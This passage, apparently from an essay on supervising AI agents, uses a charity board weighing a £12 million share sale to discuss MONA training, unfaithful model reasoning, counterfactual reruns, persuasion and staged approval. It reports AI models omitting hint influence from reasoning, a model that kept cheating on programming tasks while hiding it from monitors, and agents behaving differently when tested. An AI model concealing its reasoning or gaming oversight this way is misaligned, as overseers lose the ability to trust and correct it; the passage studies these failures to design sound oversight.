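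A drawback of MONA is that it won't reward a brilliant strategy if the overseer can't see the point of it. It also doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step, such as one misleading sentence in a valuation. And because it is a way to train agents, the board can't use it to decide whether to approve the £12 million sale. But an agent trained this way should bring an approver fewer plans that she can't follow.

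### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, but experiments have shown that this text can leave out factors that influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for choosing it.

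Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. They added a hint about the answer to each question. When a model changed its answer to follow the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models are old, and a hint in a quiz is much simpler than a bidding process. But if a model left out a commission as often as these models left out the hint, an approver reading its reasoning would usually miss it.

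Training a model to correct its stated reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers who want to use a model's reasoning as evidence therefore have a good reason not to train the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning.

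Newer models' reasoning may not be easier to follow. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor. An approver who relies on reading an agent's reasoning could therefore lose some of the protection this provides when the operator installs a better model, even if the approval rule stays the same.

A court can test a trustee's stated reasons by cross-examination. Questioning the AI agent would be less useful, because the same system would produce the answers. But the board can rerun the agent's decision with one fact changed, which a court cannot do with a trustee's. Suppose the agent recommends the sale in 18 of 20 runs when the file shows a commission for the operator, and in 9 of 20 when it shows none. The commission is evidently affecting the recommendation, whatever reasons the agent gives.

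This test requires no expertise in valuation, but it works only if the board or its adviser suspects the right fact and the agent does not recognise the test and behave differently. The adviser should run it on a copy of the whole file, since a short question about commissions would reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

Even honest reasons can persuade people more than they should. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The trustees therefore can't treat feeling convinced as evidence that the agent is right. A persuasive case isn't necessarily misleading, though, since a good case for selling the stake should also persuade the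 board.

Approvers can reduce the agent's influence by limiting how it presents its case. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the model that checks Claude Code's commands. The board needs the agent's arguments to judge a £12 million sale, so it shouldn't hide them. But it could read the terms, the list of bidders and the independent valuation first, and each trustee could write down a provisional view before reading the agent's recommendation. A critic as persuasive as the agent would also help, although Liu and colleagues' results suggest giving both systems the same word limit.

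### Refusing by default

If the board still can't tell whether the sale is sound, it could refuse, but refusing also has a downside. In the example with +10 and −10, refusing everything yields 0, compared with 2 for approving everything. Refusing what nobody understands also gives up the most original proposals, which may be the reason for using an AI agent.

The stakes on a large sale are less even. The earlier calculation for the founder's stake assumed that a good sale gains the charity £100,000 and a bad one loses £2 million for good. Approving a sale blindly is then better than refusing it only if the chance $p$ that it is bad satisfies

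$$p < \frac{£100{,}000}{£100{,}000 + £2{,}000{,}000} \approx 4.8\%.$$

At the 2% chance assumed earlier, refusing by default would cost the charity £58,000 on average. At 10%, it would save £110,000. A board that can't follow the agent's reasons has no good way to tell which chance is closer to the truth, and the agent's own confidence won't settle it. A long record would help, but the charity will sell the founder's stake only once, and the agent would need about 62 comparable sales in a row without a bad one before the board could be 95% confident that the rate was below 4.8%.

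Refusal seems the right default when the possible loss is many times the gain, the action can't be undone, and the approver has no independent evidence that the action is sound. It is a poor default for an unusual but reversible bond trade, because the approver can allow the trade without fully understanding it and see how it turns out.

### Approving in reversible stages

Sometimes the board can turn a final action into several smaller ones. Take the +10 or −10 action again, and suppose the agent can carry out a tenth of it first, for a gain or loss of 1. The result shows whether the rest is worth doing, but gives the wrong answer with probability $q$. Continuing only when the trial looks good yields

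$$0.6\,[1 + 9(1-q)] + 0.4\,[-1 - 9q] = 5.6 - 9q.$$

With a perfectly informative trial, that figure is 5.6, close to a perfect approver's 6. If the trial is misleading 20% of the time, it is 3.8, still better than asking an approver who errs 30% of the time. The approver only has to judge whether the trial went well and doesn't need to understand why the action works.

The Longleat trustees did something similar. They proposed to give Lord Bath only a power to add his younger son, and described this to Matthews as "merely a first step". Lord Bath would need their consent to use the power during his lifetime, but not in his will.

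A trial is useful only if it tests what the approver is unsure about. Selling a tenth of the founder's shares would not show whether £12 million is a fair price for the whole stake, and the buyer might not want a tenth. The agent may also perform well in a small trial and badly when more money is at stake, either because the larger task is harder or because the agent has learned to behave differently when people are watching. Some first steps also can't be undone, such as sending the company's confidential accounts to a competitor.

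The board could approve a search for other buyers and then a sale of the stake with a right to buy the shares back within a year. The buyer would charge for that right, and would have to delay the merger until it expired. From the buyer's quote, the trustees could also learn how much the buyer would pay to stop them from changing their minds, without having to read the 400-page valuation. If the buyer refuses, and neither the expert nor a critic can explain in terms the trustees can check why £12 million is enough, the charity can keep the shares. It may be able to sell them next year, but it could not buy them back after a merger.
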